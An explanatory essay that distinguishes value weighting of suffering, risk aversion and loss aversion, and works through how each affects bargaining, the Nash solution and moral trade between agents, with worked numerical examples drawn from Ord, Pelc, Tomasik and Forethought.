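# How weighting downside risk more heavily than upside affects cooperation between agents

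## What it means to weight losses more than gains

Some decision-makers give bad outcomes more weight than good outcomes of the same size. A charity's founder may believe that preventing one case of torture matters more than creating a great deal of happiness. A farmer may pay more for crop insurance than she expects to get back. An employee may resent a $1,000 pay cut far more than he would welcome a $1,000 raise. Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers have studied these attitudes, often by asking how one person should choose alone. The attitudes also matter when two or more agents (people, firms, states or any other parties that make choices) have to reach an agreement. Most agreements distribute risks as well as benefits, and parties who weigh the two differently may rank the possible agreements differently.

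The phrase "cares more about the downside" fits the founder, the farmer and the employee equally well, which is unfortunate, because they have different attitudes. The founder has made a judgement about value. The farmer dislikes risk. The employee measures his pay against what he already had. Each attitude has its own formula, and a theorem about one of them can be false of another. (The numbers in the examples below are invented for illustration, except where a named work supplies them.)

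### Good minus k times bad

The founder's attitude is a value weighting. She scores an outcome as

V = G − kB

where G is the amount of good in it, B is the amount of bad, and k is her exchange rate: the number of units of good that she needs to make up for one unit of bad. Take a project that would produce 30 units of happiness and 2 units of suffering. With k = 1 its value is +28, with k = 10 it is +10, and with k = 100 it is −170. People can agree on every fact about the project and still disagree about whether it should go ahead.

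On a lexical view, no amount of good makes up for some kinds of bad, so k is in effect infinite. Someone with this view compares two outcomes by how much of that bad they contain and considers the good only to break a tie. The bad in question may be all suffering or only extreme suffering. If k is finite, however large, some amount of happiness can still outweigh the suffering.

The number k has meaning only relative to the units used to measure good and bad. Halving the unit of good doubles k, even though nobody's values have changed. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay on what altruists should work on, Gloor (2021) argues that there seems to be no uniquely correct way to measure happiness and suffering, so anyone who calls suffering x times more important has to say exactly what they are comparing. For the long-term future, he thinks we should compare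 the best possible happiness with the worst possible suffering. Presumably nobody has experienced either, so it is hard to hold a firm opinion on k.

Many people would agree on introspection that suffering is stronger than happiness, at least within the limits of human biology. Gloor offers two interpretations. The first is that this asymmetry may be an accident of evolution, because selection was plausibly stronger against animals maximising their own rewards than against animals torturing themselves. In that case, technology might one day close the gap. The second is that creating happiness, however intense, may lack the moral urgency of relieving extreme suffering. An agent who holds the first interpretation has much more reason to revise k in the light of new evidence about minds than one who holds the second.

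Gloor classifies value systems by their practical implications. A *downside-focused* view implies that, given the facts about the world, its holders should mainly work on making bad things less likely. An *upside-focused* view gives priority to creating very good outcomes, such as a future with vast numbers of flourishing people. Besides views with an explicit k, Gloor's downside-focused group includes prioritarianism (benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is), views on which adding happy people to the world has little value in itself, and some views about preventing rights violations.

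Whether someone is downside-focused depends on her empirical beliefs as well as her values. Suppose an altruist can spend her budget either on creating g units of good or on preventing b units of bad, and she gives a unit of bad k times the weight of a unit of good. Prevention is the better use of the money when k is greater than g/b. Her values determine k, but her estimate of g/b is an empirical belief. If she thinks her money could create 200 units of good or prevent 1 unit of bad, then k = 50 makes her upside-focused. If she comes to believe that the ratio is 20, the same k makes her downside-focused. Even someone with k = 1, who weights good and bad equally, would be downside-focused if bad things were easier to prevent than good things are to create.

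Gloor puts the threshold at a k of "say 100 times or maybe 1,000 times" when weighing extreme suffering against optimised happiness. Below that, he thinks priorities become less clear and depend on further details of the view. One can read the threshold as his guess at g/b for the long-term future. It is a judgement, and he expects other people to be much more or less optimistic than he is.

The label "downside-focused" is also rather coarse for negotiators. It may cover both a pessimist with k = 2, who will accept a small harm in return for enough happiness, and someone with a lexical view, who will refuse that harm however much happiness is offered.

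### Disliking risk

An agent is risk-averse in money if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average amount, for example $50 to a fair coin-flip between $0 and $100. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Risk aversion must then come from a concave utility function, one on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the amount in dollars, $100 has a utility of 10 and the coin-flip has an expected utility of 5, which is also the utility of $25. The agent would therefore swap the coin-flip for any sure amount above $25.

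The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this account treats two different reasons for caution as one. In her *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Both turn down the coin-flip. An expected utility theorist has to give both a concave utility function, which fairly describes Alice but seems to misdescribe Bob.

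Buchak's remedy is to let agents weight the worse outcomes of a gamble directly. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

value = u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a "risk function" that turns probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better than the minimum counts for less than its probability. An agent like Bob, who values money linearly, then prices the coin-flip at 0 + 0.25 × 100 = $25. That is the same price as the square-root agent's, for a quite different reason. With more outcomes the agent starts from the minimum and adds each further step up, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far. In the extreme case r is zero unless success is certain, and only the worst outcome counts.

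These theories are called rank-dependent because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987) developed an early one by changing one axiom of expected utility theory. In Yaari's theory, the agent transforms the probabilities of payments instead of transforming the payments into utilities, as in expected utility theory. She ranks gambles by the integral of f(G(t)), where G(t) is the probability of receiving more than t and f is a nondecreasing function (Experimental Economics Center, 2006).

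One argument for rank-dependent theories comes from a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Buchak uses. If an expected utility maximiser turns down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse every version of the large one, so a concave utility function probably doesn't explain their caution over small stakes. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists the standing objections to rank-dependent theories. Agents who follow these theories may decline free information. In the most widely discussed objection, they may also make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, which would worry anyone who had signed a long contract with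 them.

### Losses against a reference point

Loss aversion needs a reference point: the status quo, or what the agent expected to get. Amounts above it count at face value, and a shortfall below it counts λ times, with λ greater than 1. In the simplest, linear version, with a reference point R, the value of an amount x is

x, if x is at least R

R − λ(R − x), if x is below R

In *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, Peters (2021) writes the same function with a coefficient that starts from zero, so λ is that coefficient plus 1. The reference point moves with expectations. A worker who expected $50 and receives $60 is $10 up, while a colleague who expected $80 and receives the same $60 is $20 down, which feels like losing $40 when λ = 2. The founder's zero, the line between good and bad, doesn't tend to move this way.

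For years the usual estimate of λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, was 2.25. It came from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, in which 25 graduate students chose among lotteries without real money at stake. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. At a λ of 1.955, a person with otherwise linear tastes would accept a coin-flip that could lose them $100 only if they could win at least $195.50.

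Estimates vary widely around the average. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the working paper behind the article, give a median of 1.69 for the raw estimates, with a long tail of high values. They also describe two earlier meta-analyses with lower results. One covered consumers' choice of brands and had a base estimate of 1.49. The other re-analysed the original data of 17 articles with a single model and found 1.31. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports values between 1.25 and 1.45 for small stakes and for stakes 200 times as large, though all the choices were hypothetical.

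A more serious challenge concerns who took part in the studies. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed representative samples of the US population, 3,000 people in all, with real payments. About half were loss *tolerant*, meaning they accepted gambles with a possible loss even when the average outcome was negative. In one sample, 60 percent took a coin-flip between winning $10 and losing $12, compared with 28 percent of a group of undergraduates. Economists asked to predict the results were about right on the students but expected the public to behave like them. Colin Camerer co-wrote both this survey and the meta-analysis, so the two papers don't come from rival camps. A λ of about 2 seems a fair summary of the published estimates but a poor guess about any one person.

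In the same survey, most of the public avoided the gamble when no loss was possible. Only 39 percent preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. So the public was more cautious than the students about gains and less cautious about losses. Chapman and colleagues model loss aversion and risk aversion separately, with λ as a kink in the function at the reference point and risk aversion as the function's curvature on either side.

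### A large k is not risk aversion

The table below shows the sure amount that each kind of agent would find exactly as good as each of two coin-flips (or, in the last row, exactly as bad).

| Attitude | Coin-flip between 0 and 100 | Coin-flip between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utility over dollars (square root) | $25 | about $146 |
| Worse outcomes weighted more, over dollars, r(p) = p² | $25 | $125 |
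| Loss aversion over dollars, λ = 2, reference point $50 | $37.50 | $150 |
| Value weighting over units of suffering, any finite k | 50 units | 150 units |

The first two agents make the same choice in the first gamble but different choices in the second. The loss-averse agent is cautious only when a gamble could leave her below her reference point. The agent who weights suffering is not cautious at all, because she is risk-neutral about amounts of suffering. She is indifferent between 50 units of suffering for certain and a coin flip between none and 100, since she multiplies both options by the same k, whether k is 1 or 1,000.

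Her k matters when a gamble contains some good, but even then it need not make her averse to risk. Suppose k = 10 and a coin flip will bring either 100 units of happiness or 20 units of suffering. She scores the gamble at half of 100 minus half of 200, which is −50, and refuses. If she were offered the average of that gamble with certainty, 50 units of happiness together with 10 units of suffering, she would also score it at −50 and refuse. Unlike a risk-averse agent, she objects to the mix of happiness and suffering rather than to the uncertainty, so removing the uncertainty doesn't change her decision.

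The attitudes do converge if happiness and suffering cancel out before she applies k, as they might within a single life, so that each outcome is one number on a line through zero. Numbers below zero are then multiplied by k, which gives her value function a kink at zero, just like that of a loss-averse person whose reference point is fixed there. She will turn down an even bet if one outcome is above zero and the other below. So whether a large k produces something like risk aversion depends on whether good and bad can offset each other before she weighs them. Many people with strong views about suffering would deny that one person's joy can cancel another's agony.

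An agent can have both attitudes. If she scores suffering at minus the square of its amount, 100 units are four times as bad as 50, and she prefers the sure 50 to the coin-flip. But a high k does not imply this preference, and neither does caution about money. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) argues that the classic definition, on which a risk-averse agent values a gamble at less than its average, only makes sense relative to an appropriate scale, which is generally not money. A person can insure her house and still be risk-neutral about how much suffering her donations prevent. A theorem about risk-averse bargainers applies to her when she negotiates about the house, but applying it to negotiations about the donations would first require showing that she is risk-averse about suffering.

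### Gains, disagreement and the Nash solution

Bargaining theorists begin with what the parties stand to gain over having no deal. For example, suppose two foundations, North and South, can obtain a joint grant of 100 units if they agree on how to divide it. If the talks fail, North has another offer worth 20 units and South has nothing. On a graph with North's payoff on the horizontal axis and South's on the vertical axis, the *disagreement point*, what each party gets without a deal, is (20, 0). The possible deals fill the triangle under the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). That line is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where neither party can gain without the other losing. A deal below the line leaves part of the grant unclaimed.

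Any deal on the frontier avoids waste, but that leaves open which one the parties should choose. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. On the graph, this deal makes the largest rectangle with one corner on the disagreement point and the opposite corner on the frontier.

| North gets | South gets | North's gain × South's gain | Same product with North's utility multiplied by 1,000 |
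|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 20 × 60 = 1,200 | 1,200,000 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 × 50 = 1,500 | 1,500,000 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 1,600,000 |
| 70 | 30 | 50 × 30 = 1,500 | 1,500,000 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 × 20 = 1,200 | 1,200,000 |

North gets 60 because of its outside offer. Peters restates Nash's proof that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must never pick a deal when both sides would prefer another available one. It must treat the parties alike when their situations are alike. Its choice must not change when unchosen deals are removed. Finally, it must satisfy covariance, which means that multiplying a party's utility function by a positive constant, or adding a fixed amount to it, does not change the underlying deal.

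Covariance explains the last column of the table. If North's director announces that the grant matters to her a thousand times more than anyone had supposed, every product in the column rises a thousandfold. The largest is still in the row where North gets 60, so caring more does not by itself get North more. The condition is less strange than it may seem, because a utility function of this kind is a summary of choices. As Buchak notes of expected utility theory, an agent's preferences fix her utility function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. No choice the director could make, among sure things or among gambles, would distinguish her old utility function from one a thousand times as large.

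Other rules can give different results after the announcement. A rule that equalised raw utility gains would cut North's share from 60 to just over 20, because each unit of the grant now gives North so much utility. A rule that maximised the sum of utilities would give North all 100. Both rules require comparing one party's utility with the other's, which the Nash solution does not, and both give the parties a reason to misstate how much they care.

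Extra risk aversion, though, can change the Nash shares even where extra intensity cannot, because a concave transformation is not a rescaling. Raising k, the weight on suffering, is not in general a rescaling either. If the agents are bargaining only over suffering, k multiplies everything and drops out, as the director's thousand did. But suppose South can offer North either 10 more units of happiness or 2 fewer units of suffering. With k = 1, North prefers the happiness, at 10 against 2. With k = 10, it prefers the reduction in suffering, at 20 against 10. Multiplying all of North's utilities by the same positive number could not reverse that ranking, and a partner who values the two offers differently has something to trade.

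## Trade between agents who price good and bad differently

When two parties disagree about how much a harm matters, each can often trade something it cares little about for something it cares about more. For example, suppose a firm could avoid causing one unit of suffering by giving up 5 units of income, and everyone involved counts a unit of income as one unit of good. (This example and others below without a named source are invented.) The owner's exchange rate is k = 1, so avoiding the suffering is worth 1 unit to him but would cost him 5, and he doesn't do it. A foundation with k = 20 would give up 20 units to avoid the same suffering. If it pays the owner between 4 and 20 units to change his methods, both are better off.

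Suppose avoiding one unit of bad means giving up c units of good. The owner will accept a payment of at least c minus his own exchange rate k, and the foundation will pay up to its own k. A price that suits both therefore exists when the two exchange rates add up to more than c. Here they add up to 21, and c is 5. If the foundation's k were only 3, the sum would be 4 and no price would suit both. Raising the foundation's k makes a deal easier to find, but it also raises the price the owner could charge.

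### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) named and analyzed exchanges like this in *Moral Trade*, which defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." His main example involves two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Without either persuading the other, they agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to anti-poverty charities for as long as he eats no meat. For a small inconvenience to Paul, the poor receive several hundred extra dollars a year. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

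Ord calls a moral trade pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. If Victoria paid a stranger to give up meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would be doing it for the money. The definition of moral trade excludes some swaps between people with moral aims. Two charity directors who exchange a car for a website redesign are making an ordinary trade, because it depends on their different needs and would work just as well if they had identical values.

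Ord works out which trades are possible by plotting every option on a graph, with one axis for how good the first party thinks it is and the other for how good the second party thinks it is. One point is the default, Ord's name for the disagreement point, and a party will refuse any option it ranks lower. Sometimes no option is better than the default for both. Ord imagines two people who could spend a Sunday afternoon working together on a good cause, but each slightly prefers working alone on their own cause to helping with the other's. They could flip a coin and both work on the winner's cause. Or they could choose one cause, and the person who favours it could redirect some of their donations to suit the other person. In the case Ord draws, both do better with this side payment than with the coin flip.

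Victoria and Paul care about different things, whereas two parties with different exchange rates may care about the same things to different degrees. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc treats trade between such parties as a distinct kind of moral trade in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), and gives two examples from conservation. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 debt-for-nature swaps have followed. Under the Amazon Fund, Norway and other rich countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Brazilians may value the forest too, but they give up more by leaving it standing, because they could use the land to reduce poverty.

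Pelc expects such trade to continue until the two sides put the same relative value on a bit more forest. That makes sense if each extra hectare matters less to Norway than the last. An agent with a fixed k never reaches this point, since the thousandth unit of suffering matters to her as much as the first. She stops trading when preventing more suffering would require her to give up more than she thinks it is worth.

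Pelc points out an odd feature of moral trade. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that her neighbour prefers raspberries, because they can swap. The foundation with k = 20 has no such reason to be glad that the firm's owner has k = 1, because if he shared its values, he would change his methods without being paid.

Trades of this sort are harder to police than ordinary ones because, as Ord points out, they require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul really has given up meat (factual trust) and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway (counterfactual trust). Receipts and money held in escrow can help with the first, but the second is harder to establish, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. These trades could also create perverse incentives, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could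 reduce the gains but is unlikely to turn them into losses, because people would stop making offers if they saw that the offers were making things worse, though this assumes that they would notice.

In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans whether they would make a moral trade with a political opponent. Each respondent imagined having $100 for a political cause while a stranger had $100 for the opposing cause. The two could instead agree to give both sums to a charity, such as a children's hospital. When the money was meant for political parties, 86.2 percent accepted the deal, and 73 percent did when it was meant for pro-choice or pro-life groups. Respondents with stronger views rated the deal's effect on the world lower, at 6.48 out of 10, compared with 7.16 among the rest.

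Pelc's model of this deal suggests why strong conviction might hinder it. Each donor values a dollar to her own side at γ, a dollar to the other side at −γ, and a dollar to the neutral cause at α. If both give to politics, their donations cancel out and each donor gets zero. If both keep the deal, each gets 200α. A donor who breaks the deal while Taylor keeps it gets an extra 100(γ − α). A stronger conviction therefore increases the reward for cheating but not the benefit of the deal. This fits the survey, in which distrust of Taylor was the most common of the listed worries. Trading partners might similarly distrust someone with a very high k.

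The choices in the survey were hypothetical, and there is little evidence from real markets. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to swap votes. A site called Repledge was set up before the 2012 election to match donations to the two parties against each other and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's request for legal advice and presumes the legal doubts ended the project. But according to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the scheme and the founder ran out of money.

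### Suffering as a kind of pollution

Ord's friends each start out in control of their own lives. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, considers groups competing for control of the same thing. His *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats have to go. Whichever group builds the first artificial general intelligence will get to decide, and each has a 50 percent chance of doing so. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so each group's expected value from fighting is 50.

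Both sides can do better by making a deal. Perhaps the ecologists care more about species diversity than the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species and adding lifelike robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as total victory. Each side would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

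The gain depends on each side having priorities that it can satisfy early and at little cost to the other. On a graph of the two sides' values, the Pareto frontier then bulges outward above the straight line that represents fighting at different odds. For illustration, Tomasik uses the curve

E = 100 − W²/100

where W is the value to the welfarists and E the value to the ecologists. When the welfarists have only a 20 percent chance of winning, fighting gives them 20 and the ecologists 80. The Nash solution on this curve is at about W = 34 and E = 88, so the weaker side still gains a good deal. But it ends up with far less than it would have got at even odds. Tomasik is frank that compromises of this kind follow power, whatever anyone thinks would be fair.

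If agents weigh good and bad outcomes in the same way, this gain from trade disappears. Tomasik notes that two risk-neutral groups with mutually exclusive aims gain nothing by compromising, because they value a guaranteed half of everything as much as a 50% chance of getting it all.

Tomasik's other comparison applies more directly to agents with a high k. Suppose that many groups in the future want to run computer programs, some of which involve suffering. For negative utilitarians, who aim to minimise suffering, the programs that involve it are like a factory's smoke. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours can often bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could similarly compensate the other groups for using slightly costlier programs that don't suffer, by giving them stars and planets that the negative utilitarians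 might otherwise have controlled.

The suffering reducers can be generous with planets because, as Tomasik puts it, they "don't need vast amounts". They want some resources for working out how to reduce suffering, but they don't plan to fill the universe with anything in particular. Most other groups in his story do, so the planets are worth more to those groups.

In Coase's problem, the law determines who has to pay. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them for permission to pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours must pay it to pollute less. Tomasik's groups have no such law, so who compensates whom depends on each group's chance of winning and what it would do if it won.

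### One project, with and without safeguards

Suppose a project would yield 100 units of good and 2 units of bad without safeguards, or 95 units of good and 0.1 units of bad with them. Agent A values an outcome at good minus bad, and agent B values it at good minus k times bad. If they reach no agreement, each has a 50 percent chance of deciding alone. Both are risk-neutral about value, so neither would give up expected value to avoid that gamble.

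| Option | Good | Bad | Value to A | Value to B, k = 100 | Value to B, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without safeguards | 100 | 2 | 98 | −100 | −1,900 |
| Run with safeguards | 95 | 0.1 | 94.9 | 85 | −5 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When k = 100, B would run the project with safeguards if it won control, since 85 is better than both 0 and −100. A would run it without them. Fighting for control therefore gives A the average of 98 and 94.9, which is 96.45, and gives B the average of −100 and 85, which is −7.5. If they agree in advance to use the safeguards, A gets 94.9 and B gets 85. Compared with fighting, B is 92.5 better off and A is 1.55 worse off. So A will refuse unless B adds something that A values at 1.55 or more, such as help with another of A's projects. B still benefits from the agreement if it gives up less than 92.5 to provide this.

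If k = 1,000, even the safeguarded project is slightly bad for B, at −5, so B would cancel the project if B won the fight. Fighting gives A 49, the average of 98 and 0, and gives B −950, the average of −1,900 and 0. The safeguarded project gives A 94.9 and B −5. Choosing it over fighting therefore gains A 45.9 and B 945, and neither has to compensate the other.

A provides the safeguards without asking for anything in return when B's k is 1,000, but wants something in exchange when k is 100, even though B's values are then closer to its own. This is because A's outcome without a deal depends on k. When k is 100, A gets most of what it wants whoever wins, so the safeguards seem to A like a small, unnecessary concession. When k is 1,000, A could lose the whole project, and it can save the project by giving up little.

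A high k gives B leverage only by making it willing to cancel the project, which happens once k passes 950, the point where 95 units of good exactly balance 0.1 units of bad. Suppose B has k = 1,000 but its charter obliges it to run the project if it gets control. The best it could then do is add the safeguards. Fighting would be worth −952.5 to B, slightly worse than before, but A's fallback would return to 96.45 and A would again want at least 1.55 to agree.

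B also does not need an even chance of winning. If B would cancel the project after winning, and its chance of winning is p, fighting gives A 98(1 − p). A prefers the safeguarded project, with no payment, if p is above about 3.2 percent. A small faction that would veto a project outright can therefore get cheap safeguards added to the project if it has a real chance of coming to power. With k = 100, A wants a payment whenever p is below 1, though the amount shrinks as p rises.

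A strong dislike of the bad weakens a party's bargaining position. At k = 1,000 the deal is worth 945 to B, and if A knew this, it could hold out for a payment it doesn't need. The possible payments from B to A range from 1.55 to 92.5 when k = 100, and from −45.9 (A pays B) to 945 when k = 1,000. The bottom of the range falls because of readiness to refuse, and the top rises because of dread of the unsafeguarded project. The payment they settle on depends on how they bargain.

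If B's k is 100, B would like A to believe that it is 1,000, because A would then agree to the safeguards for nothing and never learn that B had been willing to pay up to 92.5. Pelc points out that each party to a moral trade has a reason to misrepresent how strongly it feels. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust also arises here, because A has to judge what B would do in a situation that the deal is meant to prevent. A can be more confident in that judgment if B has cancelled similar projects at its own expense before.

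B's claim that its k is 1,000 is a bluff about its values. B could instead admit that its k is 100 and vow to cancel anyway. That would be a threat, since B would lose the 85 it gets from the safeguarded project, and A may reasonably doubt that B would do it. An agent whose k really is 1,000 doesn't need to threaten, because it would prefer to cancel.

### Views that can share the same resources

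The safeguarded project works as a compromise because it is close to the best option for A and for B with k = 1,000. How often will such an option exist? In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the long-term future will go well, Moorhouse and MacAskill call two moral views *resource-compatible* if the same resources could satisfy both almost fully. Two views can be resource-compatible even when each view's preferred use of the resources is nearly worthless by the other's standards. For example, suppose one person cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Working alone, the first would create blissful fools and the second would create wise but joyless scholars. Together they could create beings who are both very happy and very wise, an outcome of the kind Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good.

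Tomasik gives a more mechanical example, in which a staple-maker and a paperclip-maker compete for the same metal and the paperclip-maker is twice as powerful. The natural split gives a third of the metal to staples. But suppose someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside it. The staple-maker can then offer to include paperclips in its staples in exchange for more than a third of the metal, and both can get more of what they want. The new design changes the terms of the compromise even though neither side has become more powerful.

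Moorhouse and MacAskill expect large gains from moral trade in many cases. They are much less hopeful about views that don't discount the future and are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much. No modest share will satisfy people who hold such views, and each is also likely to have a very particular idea of the best use of a galaxy. If the ideal experiences on two views require different, precise arrangements of matter, a mixture may be poor on both views, so each side might as well keep its own resources.

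Similar values can make trade harder, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "narcissism of small differences." For example, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with each other.

The gains from such trade also have an upper limit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a later essay from the same research group, considers two parties with linear values who control one galaxy each. Even if they filled both galaxies with a hybrid good that was 99.999 percent as good as the ideal for each party, each would only double what it had. A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal for a hundred different value systems at once, and according to the essay, such a good probably doesn't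 exist in most cases.

These arguments all concern parties who want to build something. A downside-focused agent may mainly want to prevent something, which changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose that Builders, who value good minus bad, control 50 galaxies, and Preventers, who care only about minimizing suffering, control another 50. Both groups value outcomes linearly. As in the project above, each galaxy in use yields 100 good and 2 bad without safeguards, or 95 good and 0.1 bad with them.

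Without a deal, the Builders run their 50 galaxies without safeguards, for a value of 4,900, and create 100 units of suffering. The Preventers leave their own galaxies empty. Suppose the Preventers hand over 2 of their galaxies on condition that the Builders use safeguards everywhere. The Builders then run 52 galaxies and get a value of 52 × 94.9, or about 4,935, slightly more than before. The Preventers give up 4 percent of their galaxies, and suffering falls by about 95 percent, from 100 units to 5.2.

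The Preventers could even give away everything. The Builders would then run all 100 galaxies with safeguards and get 9,490, while suffering would be 10 units, still a tenth of what it would have been. The limit of a twofold gain holds for the Builders, whose value rises by a factor of 1.94. It doesn't meaningfully apply to the Preventers, because it follows from starting with half of the best possible outcome, and their best possible outcome is zero suffering, which they can't have half of.

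The expectation of small gains from trade therefore doesn't apply when one party mainly wants something to be absent, even if both parties' values are linear in resources, because keeping that thing absent leaves most resources free for the other party. It is also easier to satisfy two people who object to different things than two who want different things, since a galaxy can lack both of the things they object to but can't be devoted entirely to each of the things they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it using few resources, a minority that does care could bargain for large improvements. They also warn that views which weigh bads heavily have the most to lose if threats are carried out.

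The Preventers can do well even if safeguards greatly reduce the value of each galaxy to the Builders. Since they can offer as much territory as the Builders already have, they could compensate the Builders for safeguards that reduce this value by up to half. They would do worse if they controlled only 2 galaxies out of 100. Giving up one galaxy compensates the Builders for safeguards on about 30 others, so giving up both would cover roughly 61 of the Builders' 98, and suffering would continue as before in the remaining 37.

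No amount of territory helps much if the other side wants the thing the Preventers want gone. Some of Tomasik's deep ecologists might accept robot animals, but others value predation itself, with real prey. Forethought mentions that people in the future may want to punish wrongdoers excessively, and someone who wants punishment to hurt would not accept a painless version. In these cases the two aims are mutually exclusive, and two linear, risk-neutral parties again have no strict gain from compromise.

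Many downside-focused agents would also only partly fit the Preventers' role. An agent with k = 100 still wants good things. If she and the Builders agree on what counts as good, this makes a deal easier, since she loses nothing by letting them build. If she has her own exact idea of a good galaxy, she has a use for every galaxy she owns and loses something by giving one up. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument applies to that part of her values, but her concern about suffering remains easy to satisfy.

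Forethought's essay finds larger gains when many parties care a little about the same thing. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, and each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good, such as civilisations of happy people. If they act separately, they all make simulations. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain. The essay calls these shared aims moral public goods and lists improvements in animal welfare as a possible example.

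The absence of suffering could be a public good of this kind even among people who aren't downside-focused. Suppose three factions have one galaxy each. Each counts only the good in its own galaxy but minds suffering anywhere, with k = 1. Adding safeguards to a galaxy would reduce the good there by 5 units and prevent 1.9 units of suffering, so no faction will do it alone. Without an agreement, each gets 100 units of good minus 6 units of suffering across the three galaxies, or 94. If all three use safeguards, each gets 95 minus 0.3, or 94.7. As with the firm and the foundation, the agreement is worthwhile because the factions give up about 2.6 units of good for each unit of suffering prevented, which is less than the sum of their exchange rates, 3.

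A nearby downside-focused agent would then get most of what she wanted without contributing. But each faction would do even better, getting 97.8, if it skipped its own safeguards while the other two kept theirs. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can reliably solve this problem, even with very advanced technology, and thinks the best approach at present is a government that can tax everyone to pay for shared aims.

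## Settling instead of gambling

Two sides that want exactly the same thing can't trade on differences in their priorities. They may still do better by settling than by fighting, because a fight is a gamble and one of them may dislike gambles. That side may give up part of its expected winnings to avoid the risk of losing everything, much as a farmer buys crop insurance.

### What certainty is worth

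Suppose A and B are competing for a prize of 100 units, and each has an even chance of winning it all. (Examples without a named source are invented.) A's utility is the square root of what it gets, and B is risk-neutral. A's expected utility from fighting is 5, the same as from a sure 25 units, so A will accept any sure share of 25 or more. B needs at least 50, so any split that gives A between 25 and 50 suits both. If A gets 40, B gets 60, which is 10 more than it would win on average by fighting. A also prefers this split to fighting, although it gives up 10 units of expected winnings.

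The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains in utility,

(√x − 5) × (50 − x)

where x is A's share. The product peaks when x is about 37, which leaves 63 for B. So B gets more than its even odds would suggest, a pattern that bargaining theorists have studied in general form. If both sides had square-root utility, A's share could be anything from 25 to 75, and the Nash solution would be an even split. If both were risk-neutral, neither would gain from settling.

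Even risk-neutral sides gain from settling when fighting would harm them. Tomasik imagines two evenly matched bull seals that could avoid injury by splitting a harem of 100 cows instead of fighting over it. He cites the political scientist James Fearon's similar argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating a division, roughly in line with each one's chance of winning, to going to war. The insurance benefit is in addition to avoiding the harm of a fight.

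Risk aversion can also make up for some overconfidence. If A and B are risk-neutral and each believes they have a 60 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, both will hold out for 60 and fail to agree. With square-root utility, A would hold out for only 36, which leaves up to 64 for B.

How much A would give up for certainty depends on its circumstances as well as its utility function. In the table below, A always has square-root utility and each contest is for 100 units.

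| A's position | Expected winnings per contest | Least A would accept per contest |
|---|---|---|
| One contest at even odds, A owns nothing else | 50 | 25 |
| One contest with a 10 percent chance of winning, A owns nothing else | 10 | 1 |
| One contest at even odds, A already owns 1,000 | 50 | about 49.4 |
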